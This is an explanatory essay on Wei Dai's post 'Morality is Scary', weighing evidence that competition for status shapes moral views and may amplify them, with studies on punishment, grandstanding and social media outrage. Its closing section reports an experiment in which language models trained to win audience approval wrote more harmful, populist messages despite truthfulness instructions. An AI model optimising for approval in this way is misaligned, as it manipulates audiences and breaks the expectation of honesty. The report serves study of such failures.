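# "Morality is Scary": Wei Dai on status games, human morality and aligned AI

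## What "Morality is Scary" claims

"Morality is Scary" is a short post that Wei Dai published in December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. Dai argues that most people get their moral views from competing for status in their groups, and that an AI faithful to human values could therefore still bring about a terrible future. Dai is a computer engineer known in cryptography for the Crypto++ code library and for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital money that people could exchange under untraceable pseudonyms. Dai's home page also lists writing on decision theory, rationality and AI safety, much of it on the discussion site LessWrong.

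### Alignment and the hope in reflection

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its users, or humanity at large, want or value. The standard example of failure is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is capable enough to turn everything within reach into them, including people. It would do this without any hostility to people, because its goal gives no weight to their survival.

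The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses the same creature, which he calls Clippy, to show why human goals are so much harder to write down. Clippy's programmers put its goal in a slot in its code, so anyone can look there to see what it values. People have no such slot, and their values, intuitions and habits of thought are a "jumbled, interconnected mess".

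A common view is that an aligned AI should serve the values people would hold after reflection, meaning after they had reasoned about their own values with a willingness to revise them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a well-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on the attitudes people would have if they were more like the people they wish to be. The hope is that reflection would remove convictions people hold only to look good. In Carlsmith's example, Betty feels passionately about some cause, but she would drop it if she knew that the passion came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers.

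Dai doubts that most people are like Betty.

### The ghost and the virtue game

The post opens with Dai's worry that many alignment researchers and LessWrong readers have a view of human morality that fits few people besides moral philosophers and themselves. On this view, people have at least an inkling that their moral ideas are muddled, and they would gladly use reason to sort them out.

Dai's example of someone who does fit the view is Carlsmith, in a passage near the end of his essay. Carlsmith imagines a "ghost" version of himself that floats free of his body, goes anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience, and can change one thing about the world and replay history to see what happens. The ideal is fairly modest, since the ghost isn't much cleverer than Carlsmith and hasn't considered every argument. But other people's lives are vivid to it even when they are hazy to him,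 and if it would say "don't", he would be inclined to listen.

Carlsmith's essay as a whole is an odd example of faith in reflection, because most of it attacks the theory that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He argues that different ways of idealizing someone may produce different values, and that nothing settles which way is right. He also discusses a friend who feared that his idealized self might turn out to be a Voldemort, and answers that the friend could reject that self. This doesn't matter much for Dai's purpose, because Dai needs an example of someone who suspects his moral view is partial and looks for correction, and Carlsmith has that attitude whatever he thinks of the theory.

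In a comment under that essay, Dai wrote that morality as people practise it seems to be partly a tool for cooperation, partly a weapon for bringing down rivals, and partly a game in which ordinary people gain status by showing virtue and philosophers gain it by showing sophistication. He asked whether the idealized self still lives in a world where morality is used in these ways. Carlsmith replied that his ghost stands outside society and so has little signalling to do, though it starts with values he acquired inside society.

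Dai contrasts the ghost with a long quotation from Will Storr's *The Status Game* (2021), a popular book about the human drive for status. Status is the esteem or deference that a person receives from others in a group. A status game is the competition for status within a group, together with the group's shared rules for what earns and loses it. According to Turner's (2021) review, *How to win the virtue game*, Storr sorts these games into three kinds. People win dominance games by force, success games by talent and achievement, and virtue games by showing their goodness and ideological purity. In the passage Dai quotes, Storr places morality in the third kind, writing that "the moral reality we live in is a virtue game."

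Status is the reward that gets people to put others' interests ahead of their own, so calling morality a status game isn't meant as an insult. Status is also why billionaires pay for libraries and scholarships. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the donors may have given a kidney to a relative and so could not have been anonymous. Status also motivates people in private, because they enjoy the approval of an imagined audience.

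People treat their moral beliefs as facts. In one study that Storr mentions, they found it easier to believe that God could change the laws of physics than that God could change moral truths. But Storr makes the unsettling claim that evolution supplied only a couple of vague instructions, to try to appear virtuous and to favour your own group. The rest, he says, is shared imagination, and it varies enormously. For the Malagasy people of Madagascar, it is taboo to eat a blind hen or to dream about blood. Marie Stopes, the birth-control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, was an antisemite and a eugenicist who thought the community had an urgent duty to stop the "unfit" from having children. Gandhi, in protesting against British rule, complained that Europeans wanted to drag Indians down to the level of black Africans, whom he described with contempt. Storr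 sees little point in blaming him for this, because Gandhi was playing by the rules of a different game.

The example most relevant to Dai's contrast is the writer Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931 and later described the rapture of conversion. "There is now an answer to every question," he wrote, and doubt belonged to the past. The young Koestler is the opposite of Carlsmith with his ghost. He had found a morality and a heroic part to play in it, and he did not want it corrected at all.

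In an interview with Thought Economics, Storr says that people can join such a group by sharing its belief, but to gain rank they have to act on the belief and police other people's. He gives the example of a woman who joined the anti-vaccine movement by accepting that drug companies were conspiring. To rise in it, she had to leave her child unvaccinated, confront her doctor and post about it all on social media. A game like this can also trap people who ought to know better. Turner retells Storr's account of the satanic abuse panic of the 1980s, when police, doctors, counsellors and journalists came to believe that devil-worshippers were abusing children in bizarre rituals. There was no evidence of blood sacrifices, but too many people's status depended on the story for them to give it up.

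Turner found Storr's book entertaining and often obvious, and reports that Storr admits his knowledge is broad but shallow. Dai recommends the book highly, but the only evidence the post gives for the account of morality is that it matches Dai's understanding of history and observations of other people.

### The argument in steps

Dai concludes that solving the alignment problem, or at least "some versions of" it, would probably not rule out astronomical waste or astronomical suffering. Astronomical waste means that a civilization with the resources of many star systems achieves only a small fraction of the good they make possible. Astronomical suffering is misery on the same scale. Dai adds that "a part of me" is more scared of many futures in which people have solved alignment than of one in which a paperclip maximizer wipes out biological life.

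This sounds like a preference for extinction, and one commenter objected that even rather bad aligned futures would be far better than paperclips. Dai replied that the fear came from a selfish part and from a part that leans towards negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The fear makes some sense from both positions, since a dead universe contains no suffering and a dead person can't be harmed by someone else's morality. An ordinary utilitarian, who also counts happiness, would prefer almost any aligned future to paperclips, as Dai conceded, and would worry mainly about waste. Dai doesn't claim to hold either view, or to know what the right values are.

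Dai never sets the argument out in premises, and one reader complained that the post lacked a concrete scenario in which success at alignment leads to dystopia. A reconstruction from the post and Dai's later remarks would go like this:

1. Status games, and not reflection, form most people's moral views.
2. Status games amplify arbitrary parts of human value, sometimes into atrocity.
3. An AI aligned to people's values would serve the views that status games had formed, with far greater power than people have now.

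Therefore solving alignment is not enough for a good future.

Dai's claim about where moral views come from is psychological, and it covers philosophers too. When a commenter pointed out that moral philosophers also play a status game, Dai agreed at once, adding that theirs happens to reward careful argument. Dai has elsewhere said the same of LessWrong, where people gain status by catching others being careless, and admitted that from outside this must look as absurd as any other niche game. The premise is therefore about what groups reward. If this is right, people who reflect well on moral questions do so partly because they were lucky enough to join a group that rewards it.

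Amplification is the process by which competition or technology turns a small or arbitrary moral emphasis into a strong one. Dai did not use the word in the 2021 post, but did four years later. The passage quoted from Storr is much better evidence that moral emphases are arbitrary than that they are amplified. A taboo on blind hens looks random to an outsider, but nothing in the quotation shows that competition for status made the taboo stronger over time. Dai remarks in the comments that people's concern for one another's happiness, where it is weak compared with their other values, has not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality. The post does not discuss social media or AI as amplifiers. Dai raises AI in this role only in the comments, worrying about what will happen once everyone uses AI advisers to play status games.

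The step to AI depends on what "aligned" means, which is presumably why Dai wrote "some versions". If an aligned AI gives people what they currently want, the premise is close to a truism. If it gives them what they would want after reflection, the outcome depends heavily on whether they would agree to reflect and what they would accept as reflection. Carlsmith sees the same difficulty, writing that some people might endorse a procedure that fixes certain values and beliefs very early, and so settle into a permanently ignorant state that they are quite happy with. That would be a case of lock-in, where values become practically impossible to change. Another question is whose values count. Dai points out that some researchers leave value aggregation, the combining of many people's values into one goal or decision, outside the alignment problem.

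The conclusion of "Morality is Scary" is weaker than the title suggests. Someone could accept all of it and still think that alignment is worth solving and that most aligned futures would be good.

### Why Dai thinks the problem is easy to miss

On 9 November 2025 Dai published a list of AI safety problems that Dai had spent years trying to get others to see. "Morality is scary" appears in the part on "human-AI safety", which covers risks of extinction, similar catastrophe or vast suffering that arise from the interaction between human nature and AI design. Nearby entries include conflicts between different people's values, the desire for things like status that one person can gain only at another's expense, and the chance that power granted by AI will corrupt people. Dai attributes much of human morality to "status games amplifying random aspects of human value" and calls the results "frightening".

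The list grew out of a distinction that Dai (2025) had drawn shortly before in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand, while illegible ones are obscure to them or sit in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but won't hold back because of a problem they can't see. Solving legible problems may therefore do little good or even harm, because it removes the reasons for delay and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai also concludes that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

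The weak point is the assumption that leaders stop when they see a problem. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" episode, a very legible failure. The same commenter suggested that most philosophical problems could wait until people had built a corrigible AI, one that lets them correct it. But somebody would still have to decide when and how to correct it, and the commenter granted that public pressure could turn right answers into wrong ones. If Dai is right about where the public's moral views come from, those views would enter the AI through such corrections.

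The people building AI may not be well placed to notice any of this. Dai compares the situation to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists, and adds that ethics, unlike physics, has no settled body of results for the engineers to learn. Another obstacle is that hardly anyone wants to discuss the link between morality and status. Storr told Thought Economics that successful hunters in hunter-gatherer societies come home and play down their catch, and that people hide their interest in status even from themselves. Dai says of moral views in particular that nobody wants to admit they hold a value in order to win a status game, because admitting it would lower their status. Dai suspects that this may be unfixable, whatever progress people make in technology or philosophy.

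## Do moral beliefs come from competition for status?

It is easy to run together several claims about morality and status, and to take evidence for one of them as evidence for the rest. There are at least four:

1. People display their morality to gain status.
2. Status rewards shape what people sincerely believe is right.
3. Morality evolved because it won status for those who had it.
4. People want status for its own sake.

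Dai's argument depends on the claim that people sincerely believe in their morality. If they were only pretending, they would have other values that an AI could in principle serve instead. The desire for status itself is a separate entry on Dai's 2025 list. It would cause trouble even if it didn't influence anyone's moral views, because not everyone can be the most admired. The evolutionary claim is about distant ancestors, so it could be true even if people now hold their moral views for quite different reasons.

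### Punishing people to look trustworthy

The best experiments on this question study punishment. People will pay to punish someone who has wronged a stranger, even though they seem to gain nothing from it. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes that they gain a reputation for being trustworthy, because punishing selfishness gives others a reason to think the punisher won't be selfish either.

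In the model, a Signaller can punish selfishness at some loss to itself, and a Chooser then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy and others would exploit the Chooser, who can't see which is which. The model assumes that trustworthy people usually lose less on balance by punishing, because they benefit from deterring selfishness for the same reasons they benefit from cooperating. Let *b* be the chance that a Signaller is trustworthy multiplied by what the Chooser would gain from such a partner, and *c* the chance that the Signaller is exploitative multiplied by what the Chooser would lose. A punisher is then worth accepting if trustworthy people are more than *c/b* times as likely as exploitative ones to lose little by punishing. If *c/b* is 2, the Chooser can expect to lose by accepting a random stranger, but to gain by accepting a punisher as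 long as that likelihood ratio is above 2.

The model also implies that people should punish less when they have a better way to show they can be trusted, such as helping someone directly. Jordan and colleagues tested this on online workers playing for small sums. A player could first pay to punish somebody who had refused to share money. A Chooser who knew what the player had done then decided how much money to entrust to them, the experimenters tripled it, and the player decided how much to give back. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and the punishers did return 8 points more. When players also had a chance to share money themselves, the proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishing increased the amount Choosers sent by only 4 points, compared with 37 points for sharing.

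So people gain by displaying their morality, and they adjust the display according to what they expect to gain. But these players knew a Chooser would judge them, so the results don't show what they would have felt if they had been alone.

*Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) reports seven online experiments in which 8,440 anonymous subjects rated their outrage at a player who kept 30 cents instead of splitting it. Nobody could reward them for their ratings, and in most of the experiments they only imagined that the player had done this. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 30.2 among subjects who also got a chance to share money and 35.2 among those who didn't. In four experiments with 6,076 people, subjects could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents away from the selfish player. Of those with no chance to share, 32% did so, compared with 27% of those who had one.

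Jordan and Rand's explanation is that many people assume by default that their reputation is at stake, because it usually is and checking takes effort. In their example, an office worker misses a collection for the homeless because of a meeting, and later sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. The worker will be angrier than if they had been able to give, even though no colleague will hear about it.

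This is the nearest thing to experimental evidence that status shapes sincere moral feeling, because anonymous outrage is hard to dismiss as a show for others. The effect is small, though, at five points against a standard deviation of about 30. Reputation may also explain some of the remaining outrage, since a chance to share weakens the motive without removing it. In three of the experiments, subjects' beliefs about how good punishment would make them look statistically accounted for 61% of the effect on outrage. But Jordan and Rand asked about those beliefs after the outrage ratings, so the anger may have come first. In one experiment, subjects also reported more concern with "thinking I am a good person" than with looking good to others (3.4 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale), and wanting to think well of oneself is not obviously a desire for status.

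They also found that being able to share affected anonymous punishment most among people who did worse on reasoning and comprehension questions. This suggests that thinking carefully can make people less influenced by reputation when no one is watching. Performance on these questions made no such difference to outrage.

The larger limitation is that Dai's premise is that status games form moral views themselves, but none of these experiments changed anyone's mind about whether selfishness is wrong. Reputation only made people somewhat more or less angry about something they already considered wrong.

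### Grandstanding and anonymous kidneys

Another approach is to ask people why they talk about morality. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) reports six such studies of American students, online workers and samples matched to the US population, the largest with 2,519 people. Moral grandstanding means using moral talk to gain status. The studies' ten-item questionnaire separates "prestige strivings", the wish to inspire people and win their respect, from "dominance strivings", the wish to shame or silence opponents. On a scale from 1 to 7, people averaged between 4 and 5 for prestige and about 2.5 for dominance.

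In the last study, a general desire for status correlated modestly with prestige strivings (0.29) and dominance strivings (0.28). Prestige strivings correlated more strongly (0.46) with "social vigilantism", the tendency to correct other people's mistaken views. When Grubbs and colleagues put vigilantism, narcissistic traits and the desire for status into one statistical model, the desire for status no longer predicted either kind of striving. This isn't decisive, because the narcissism questions partly measure status-seeking too. But anyone with strong convictions, such as an abolitionist, might agree that "my moral/political beliefs should be inspiring to others" without caring about their own status.

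The answers may also understate grandstanding, since few people will admit on a questionnaire that they share their beliefs to show that they are better than others. Grubbs and colleagues point out that a grandstander can still be completely sincere. Their scale measures what people hope to get from voicing a belief, not how they came to have it.

Storr's figure for anonymous organ donations is much weaker evidence than this, since it doesn't separate gifts to relatives from gifts to strangers. It would be more useful to compare only people who gave to strangers, but the passage Dai quotes doesn't include their number. Even a donor who gave to a stranger might have wanted to meet them out of curiosity or to make a friend, rather than for status.

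### Approval in private

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, has proposed a way that other people's opinions could shape sincere values. *Social drives 2* (2025) treats the brain as a system that learns from reward signals. These signals reflect dozens of innate drives, making pain bad and eating when hungry good, for example. Byrnes calls one of them Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when they are with a friend or someone they admire who seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased.

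The same signal fires more faintly when people only imagine what the friend would think. Imagining takes little effort, so Byrnes suspects that people do it perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when putting on a pair alone at home.

Byrnes links pride to values by adding that people who think about themselves tend to picture how others would see them. A desire that would look good to others comes to feel like part of who they really are, and one that would look bad feels like an urge that gets in the way. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, they will regret a skipped walk and blame their addiction to a silly book. If their friends are bookish, they will regret the skipped reading and blame their restlessness.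 In a follow-up post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse are roughly "whatever kinds of desires would impress our friends and idols".

This is close to Dai's premise, and Byrnes cites "Morality is Scary" for the point that people can come to care deeply about almost anything because those around them do. But Approval Reward differs somewhat from a desire for status. Someone who brings a friend good news enjoys the friend's happiness directly, and any gain in the friend's esteem is a by-product. Byrnes admits that the two accounts predict roughly the same behaviour. Byrnes also proposes a separate Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's suffering unpleasant in itself. If that is right, part of people's concern for one another doesn't depend on approval.

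The evidence so far is mostly introspection and everyday examples. Byrnes places the mechanism in small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says that some of the necessary groups are not yet known to science. The theory is also still changing. In June 2026, Byrnes told readers of an older account, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, that very little of it was still worth reading.

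One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward can explain why people keep punishing rule-breakers once everyone knows that doing so looks good, but not how anyone started. Byrnes replied with a two-stage story. People first get angry at others for ordinary selfish reasons, as when one sister wants pizza for dinner and the other is pushing for sushi. Everyone then learns to read anger as a sign of what a person values, so people can get angry to be seen valuing the right things.

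### Cooperation, upbringing and fixed values

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues hold that morality is a set of rules for cooperation. In ethnographic records from 60 societies, they found that people almost always regarded behaviour such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting others' property as good. This is evidence against the view that moral codes are entirely arbitrary. It is weaker evidence against the idea that status motivates people to follow them, because esteem may be how groups reward their members for cooperating, as Storr himself says. Groups whose members cooperate well can also treat outsiders terribly.

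Ordinary upbringing is a more direct rival to the status explanation. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules common around them, follow them and punish those who break them. Much of this seems to happen quickly and without deliberate thought. A Malagasy child may learn that blind hens are taboo in this way, without competing for status, just as the child learns the Malagasy language. Upbringing is a weaker explanation for an adult conversion like Koestler's, which broke with the rules he had grown up with.

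A commenter under "Morality is Scary" rejected the premise more completely, arguing that people already have values which are "to a large extent genetic and immutable", and that status games only determine which values they pretend to have. Dai asked for a fuller explanation. The commenter hadn't written one, but pointed to existing ideas about signalling and to Yudkowsky's "belief in belief", in which people think they ought to believe something and mistake this for believing it.

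If the commenter is right, the moral views that frighten Dai are a pretence, and people's true values are more stable. But Jordan and Rand's subjects had nobody to deceive, and status cues still affected their outrage. The commenter could answer that they were deceiving themselves, but that kind of pretending is very like sincere belief, and people still vote and punish according to these beliefs. Genes also change far too slowly to explain why Marie Stopes's eugenics went from respectable to shocking within a century. Perhaps how much people care about themselves, their friends and strangers has stayed the same, while the moral codes built on this have changed. It is hard to tell, because the commenter defined a person's true values as the ones that make the person seem most like a rational agent, and these would be very difficult to work out for any real person.

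Dai concedes that moral philosophers play a status game too, which somewhat weakens the premise. The phrase "status games, and not reflection" treats the two as alternatives, but a philosopher who reasons carefully because colleagues admire careful reasoning is doing both. Similarly, a chess player who only wants the trophy still has to find good moves. The important question is whether a group gives esteem for something that tracks good reasons, and finding a status motive behind a moral view doesn't answer it.

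### Can "status" explain anything?

Dai defended the status view at more length on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Dai argued that, from the perspective of evolution, people have morality to help them win, or at least not lose, their local status game. On this view, it is surprising that anyone tries to be impartial. Dai advised being more sceptical when people say they are committed to impartially doing the most good. Even if they are entirely sincere, their commitment may not hold when their group starts rewarding something else.

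One critic replied that people on LessWrong use "status" like a magic word, to explain everything without ever defining it, and that one of the works they cite most is a book about improvised theatre. The critic particularly disliked the argument, which Dai has also made elsewhere, that people avoid the subject because talking about status lowers their own. If both talk and silence about status are evidence for the theory, nothing could be evidence against it.

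Dai conceded that the idea is "not very scientific or well studied", and offered Storr's book and Geoffrey Miller's *Virtue Signaling* as sources. Dai's case for it rested on three kinds of behaviour that Dai found hard to explain without status. All humans are moral, yet their moralities vary enormously between communities. People sometimes abandon their values, or fail to act on them, even though no argument has changed their minds. Whole communities sometimes become very extreme for no apparent intellectual reason.

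Another commenter thought that status played only a small part in any of these and suggested other causes, which they called amateur guesses. One was that moralities differ because people grow up in different cultures and then make friends with those who share their values. This seems to me a better explanation of the content of those moralities, because rewarding people for following a group's rules doesn't explain why the group has those rules and not others.

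The commenter attributed failures to act on values to competing desires, as when a hungry person eats a burger despite thinking that eating meat is wrong. That explains lapses, but Dai's premise requires cases where the belief itself changes, as when someone joins a new circle of friends and stops thinking that eating meat is wrong without having heard a new argument. The commenter also suggested that communities become extreme through shocking events and the departure of moderates, which leaves a more radical group behind.

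The evolutionary claim fared worst, with a third participant objecting that Dai had taken a crude model of human social life, held it fixed, and given "the" reason why moral beliefs exist. Dai agreed that this was "too strong or over simplified", and asked whether some other evolutionary view would make impartiality less surprising. The critic thought nobody could give a separate evolutionary account of impartiality, just as nobody could give one of algebraic geometry. In the critic's view, evolution produced general abilities. People now support impartial kindness for a mix of reasons that varies from person to person: they think it correct, it feels good, their culture respects it well enough, and it shows that they are willing to cooperate.

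This mixture fits the experiments better than Dai's original claim does. Reputation changed outrage by a few points, as one would expect if status were one of several influences.

### What would count against the premise

To test whether moral beliefs come from competition for status, a researcher would have to say in advance whose esteem a person wants and what those people reward. Otherwise, a defender of the idea can explain any dissenter by saying that they want the approval of an imaginary audience. Byrnes comes close to this when he says that rebels are almost certainly following norms too, perhaps those of a film character or a historical figure.

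Researchers could test this on people who move between groups, such as emigrants or students who leave a religious town for a secular university. If status forms moral views, their private views should drift towards what the new group admires, even when nobody has argued for those views, and the drift should be fastest in those who most want the group's esteem. If they changed what they said in public but gave the same answers as before in anonymous surveys decades later, that would be strong evidence against the premise and make the fixed-values reply much more plausible. If their views drifted at the same rate whether or not the new views won them esteem, ordinary learning would be enough to explain the drift.

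Byrnes thinks that sociopaths feel Approval Reward weakly or not at all, and that they also feel sympathy weakly. If he is right, and their morality differs from other people's, we couldn't tell which of the two was responsible.

A longer version of Jordan and Rand's experiments would be more useful. Researchers could vary what an admired group praises, then ask people anonymously, weeks later, what they think is right. Dai similarly suggested on the EA Forum that effective altruists build an explicit model of how status and philosophy drive moral movements, including their own, and test its predictions.

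## How competition for status can push moral views to extremes

In Jordan and Rand's experiments, reputation shifted outrage by only about five points out of 100. An effect that small could still matter if it built up over many years, with each generation of a group starting where the last one stopped. The second step of Dai's argument, amplification, depends on such a build-up.

A group can start to express a view more strongly without believing it more strongly. Someone who thinks that eating meat is mildly wrong may learn to call it murder online, because friends applaud, and still think in private that it is mildly wrong. Expression is much easier to measure than belief, so most of the evidence is about expression. But Dai's claim is about people's values, and stronger expression doesn't establish that those have changed. Expression can still do harm by itself, since a crowd can punish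 someone for breaking a rule that few of its members believe in.

### Outbidding and drift

Outbidding happens when members of a group gain status by going slightly beyond its norm. In a circle of vegetarians, for example, giving up meat impresses nobody, so a member who wants to stand out gives up eggs as well. Once enough people copy this, the group expects it, and the next ambitious member has to give up honey. This can happen without anyone planning it or hearing an argument that eating honey is wrong. The direction depends on what the group happened to admire at the start, so a circle that admired thrift would have become more extreme about thrift instead.

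Dai suggested in May 2021 that a group's beliefs can drift at random, as fashions do, because beliefs, like clothes, serve partly as signals. Dai made the point in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had written about how competition could derail people's efforts to work out what they want. Dai was talking about standards of good reasoning rather than directly about moral values, but a group that reasons badly is also less likely to notice its moral mistakes. Dai added that new technology can disrupt these standards without anyone intending it, and named cable news and social media as recent cases.

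Dai suggested that some groups had hit on effective standards by chance, and that these then spread through conquest or because other groups adopted them to keep up. On this account, competition between groups would have corrected some of the drift caused by signalling within them. Christiano hoped that AI systems could compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while they thought about their values. Dai worried that in such a world nothing obvious would stop a group from drifting.

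Christiano replied that he saw little empirical support for widespread and permanent backsliding. Dai agreed there was no direct evidence that it would be permanent, since nobody can see the far future, but thought the backsliding already under way was severe. For example, several people close to Dai had become certain that the American election had been stolen through hacked voting machines, and Dai could not talk them out of it. This shows how stubbornly people can hold to an error, but it is a poor example of drifting moral values, and status may have had little to do with it.

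### A toy example

The following numbers illustrate how amplification could work, and are not evidence that it does. Suppose that each group has a total moral concern of 1 to divide among its values. One group gives purity a weight of 0.01 and another gives it 0.02, a difference of 0.01 that nobody would notice. Competition then multiplies both weights by 1.1 each round, where a round is the time a group takes to get used to a new norm. The gap grows by the same factor:

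gap after *n* rounds = 0.01 × 1.1ⁿ

The gap is still only 0.07 after 20 rounds, but about 0.45 after 40. By then, one group gives purity a weight of roughly 0.45, almost half of its moral concern, while the other gives it roughly 0.91 and cares about little else.

This result depends on the assumption that each weight grows in proportion to its current size. It isn't obvious that the vegetarians' outbidding works this way. If each round added 0.01 to both weights, they would reach 0.41 and 0.42 after 40 rounds. Both groups would have become extreme, but the gap would still be 0.01. For the gap to grow, the group that cares more about purity must also offer bigger rewards for caring even more. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence. The result is also very sensitive to the growth factor. At 1.05, the gap is only 0.07 after 40 rounds, and at anything below 1 it shrinks. Drift is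 also slower. A weight that moved up or down by 0.01 at random each round would typically be about 0.06 from its starting point after 40 rounds.

Growth would have to stop soon after round 40, because no weight can exceed 1. In real groups it would probably stop sooner, because extreme demands drive members away, provoke outsiders and get in the way of other things people want, such as dinner with their parents. Suppose these pressures reduce the factor by half the size of the gap. The factor then falls to 1 when the gap reaches 0.2, and the groups stay that far apart. Whether amplification ends in atrocity or mild eccentricity therefore depends on how strong these pressures are and how early they start.

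### Enforcing a norm that few believe in

People who privately think a norm is absurd can help keep moral views from becoming extreme by saying so. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, give a reason why this check can fail. They begin with the mass suicide at Jonestown in 1978, when over 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died by poison. One member, Christine Miller, argued against it in front of the congregation, and a chorus of other members criticised her. They say nobody will ever know whether her critics were true believers or were trying to hide their own doubts.

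Their theory is that going along with a norm doesn't prove that someone believes in it, because they may only want approval. Criticising a dissenter is more convincing, because true believers do that. In their first experiment, participants at a wine tasting had to decide whether to agree with a consensus they had reason to doubt, and then judged one another's performance. Those who had given in to social pressure publicly criticised the lone dissenter. A second experiment found the same pattern when people evaluated an academic text. In a third, people who enforced a norm came across as genuine supporters of it.

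This matters for the toy example because most norms are self-limiting, in that people have less reason to enforce them as compliance rises. False enforcement removes this limit, since more pressure creates more people who feel they have to prove their sincerity. But the experiments were about wine and academic prose, and they showed public support growing without any growth in belief. An unpopular norm like this might collapse once people learned what everyone else really thought, or it might last long enough for children, who see only the public behaviour, to grow up believing in it. A one-session experiment can't show which is more likely.

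*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) uses a computer model to show that such a spiral can also fail to start. In the model, a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. When every agent was connected to every other, support never snowballed. When agents saw only their immediate neighbours, the norm could take hold in one place and then spread. Surprisingly, adding true believers or links between distant agents made this less likely. If real groups are similar, small and isolated ones are most at risk, and an internet that connected everyone to everyone might even help prevent these spirals.

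Enforcing a norm can also arouse suspicion. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out that audiences are often quite sensitive to the possibility that someone is enforcing a norm to hide their own deviance. The member who denounces honey most loudly may lead the others to suspect them of eating it. This reduces what people can gain by outbidding, at least among those who know them well.

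### Outrage on social media

Social media counts the approval each post receives. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues studied Twitter debates on contentious topics and found that each word with both moral and emotional content was associated with an increase of about 20% in a tweet's expected retweets, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025). Outbidding needs roughly this kind of reward, one that rises with each step. But the finding is only a correlation, and people may use such words most about events that others would have shared anyway.

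In a 2021 study in *Science Advances*, Brady's team found that users who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* reports that the people whose outrage grew in this way were mainly political moderates. That is a reason to doubt that moderates will keep a group's norms stable, but it may also mean that the extreme users had little room left to escalate. The study measured what people posted, so users who learned to express more outrage may not have felt more of it.

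In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users, close to the time they posted, how outraged they felt, and asked observers to judge the users' outrage from their messages. Observers consistently saw more outrage than the users reported, especially observers who spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the outrage of the whole network, and came to see hostile talk as more normal and groups as more extreme. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found a data-processing error that had duplicated observations in three of the five studies, corrected it, and still reproduced all the reported effects.

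This complicates the claim that social media makes people angrier, because readers seem to imagine much of the anger. Some authors may have exaggerated, but Brady has said that the initial data suggest this can't be the whole explanation. Such misperception could also amplify a norm even if nobody wants to outdo anyone. If people think their group's norm is 10% stronger than it is and only try to match it, the norm grows by the factor of 1.1 in the toy example. These experiments don't settle whether people really do adjust to the inflated norm, round after round.

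It isn't clear how much of this is about status. If reputation drives online anger, people should be angrier under their own names. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. However, people who feel strongly may also be more willing to sign their names, and Rost and colleagues found that the difference was larger among people with an intrinsic motive.

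Some evidence suggests that condemnation by others changes what people feel, not only what they post. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* found that people feel more punitive towards a wrongdoer when they think others condemn the act too. The paper suggests that a few strong condemners online could draw in whoever comes across them, until the punishment is greater than is useful, but it leaves the conditions under which this happens to future experiments. Even if it does happen, people could become angrier at one wrongdoer without changing their view of what is wrong.

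### AI advisers and the competition for esteem

Dai worried about people using AI advisers to play status games, including the game of moral philosophy, which Dai feared AI would disrupt in an unpredictable and possibly dangerous way. An adviser could find the words a group will admire most, and it could also change how sure the player feels. Researchers have begun to study both effects, though not in the context of status games.

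The most relevant experiment on winning an audience is in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two competing messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

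The trained models won more often, beating an even split by up to 4.9 percentage points in the election task. They also produced more harmful content in nine out of ten comparisons, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. For one candidate, the original model wrote of a "powerful defender of our Constitution". Nobody had asked for an enemy, but the audience preferred a message with one, and after training the model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

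The headline figures sound worse than the absolute ones, as this table of the version with audience comments shows.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
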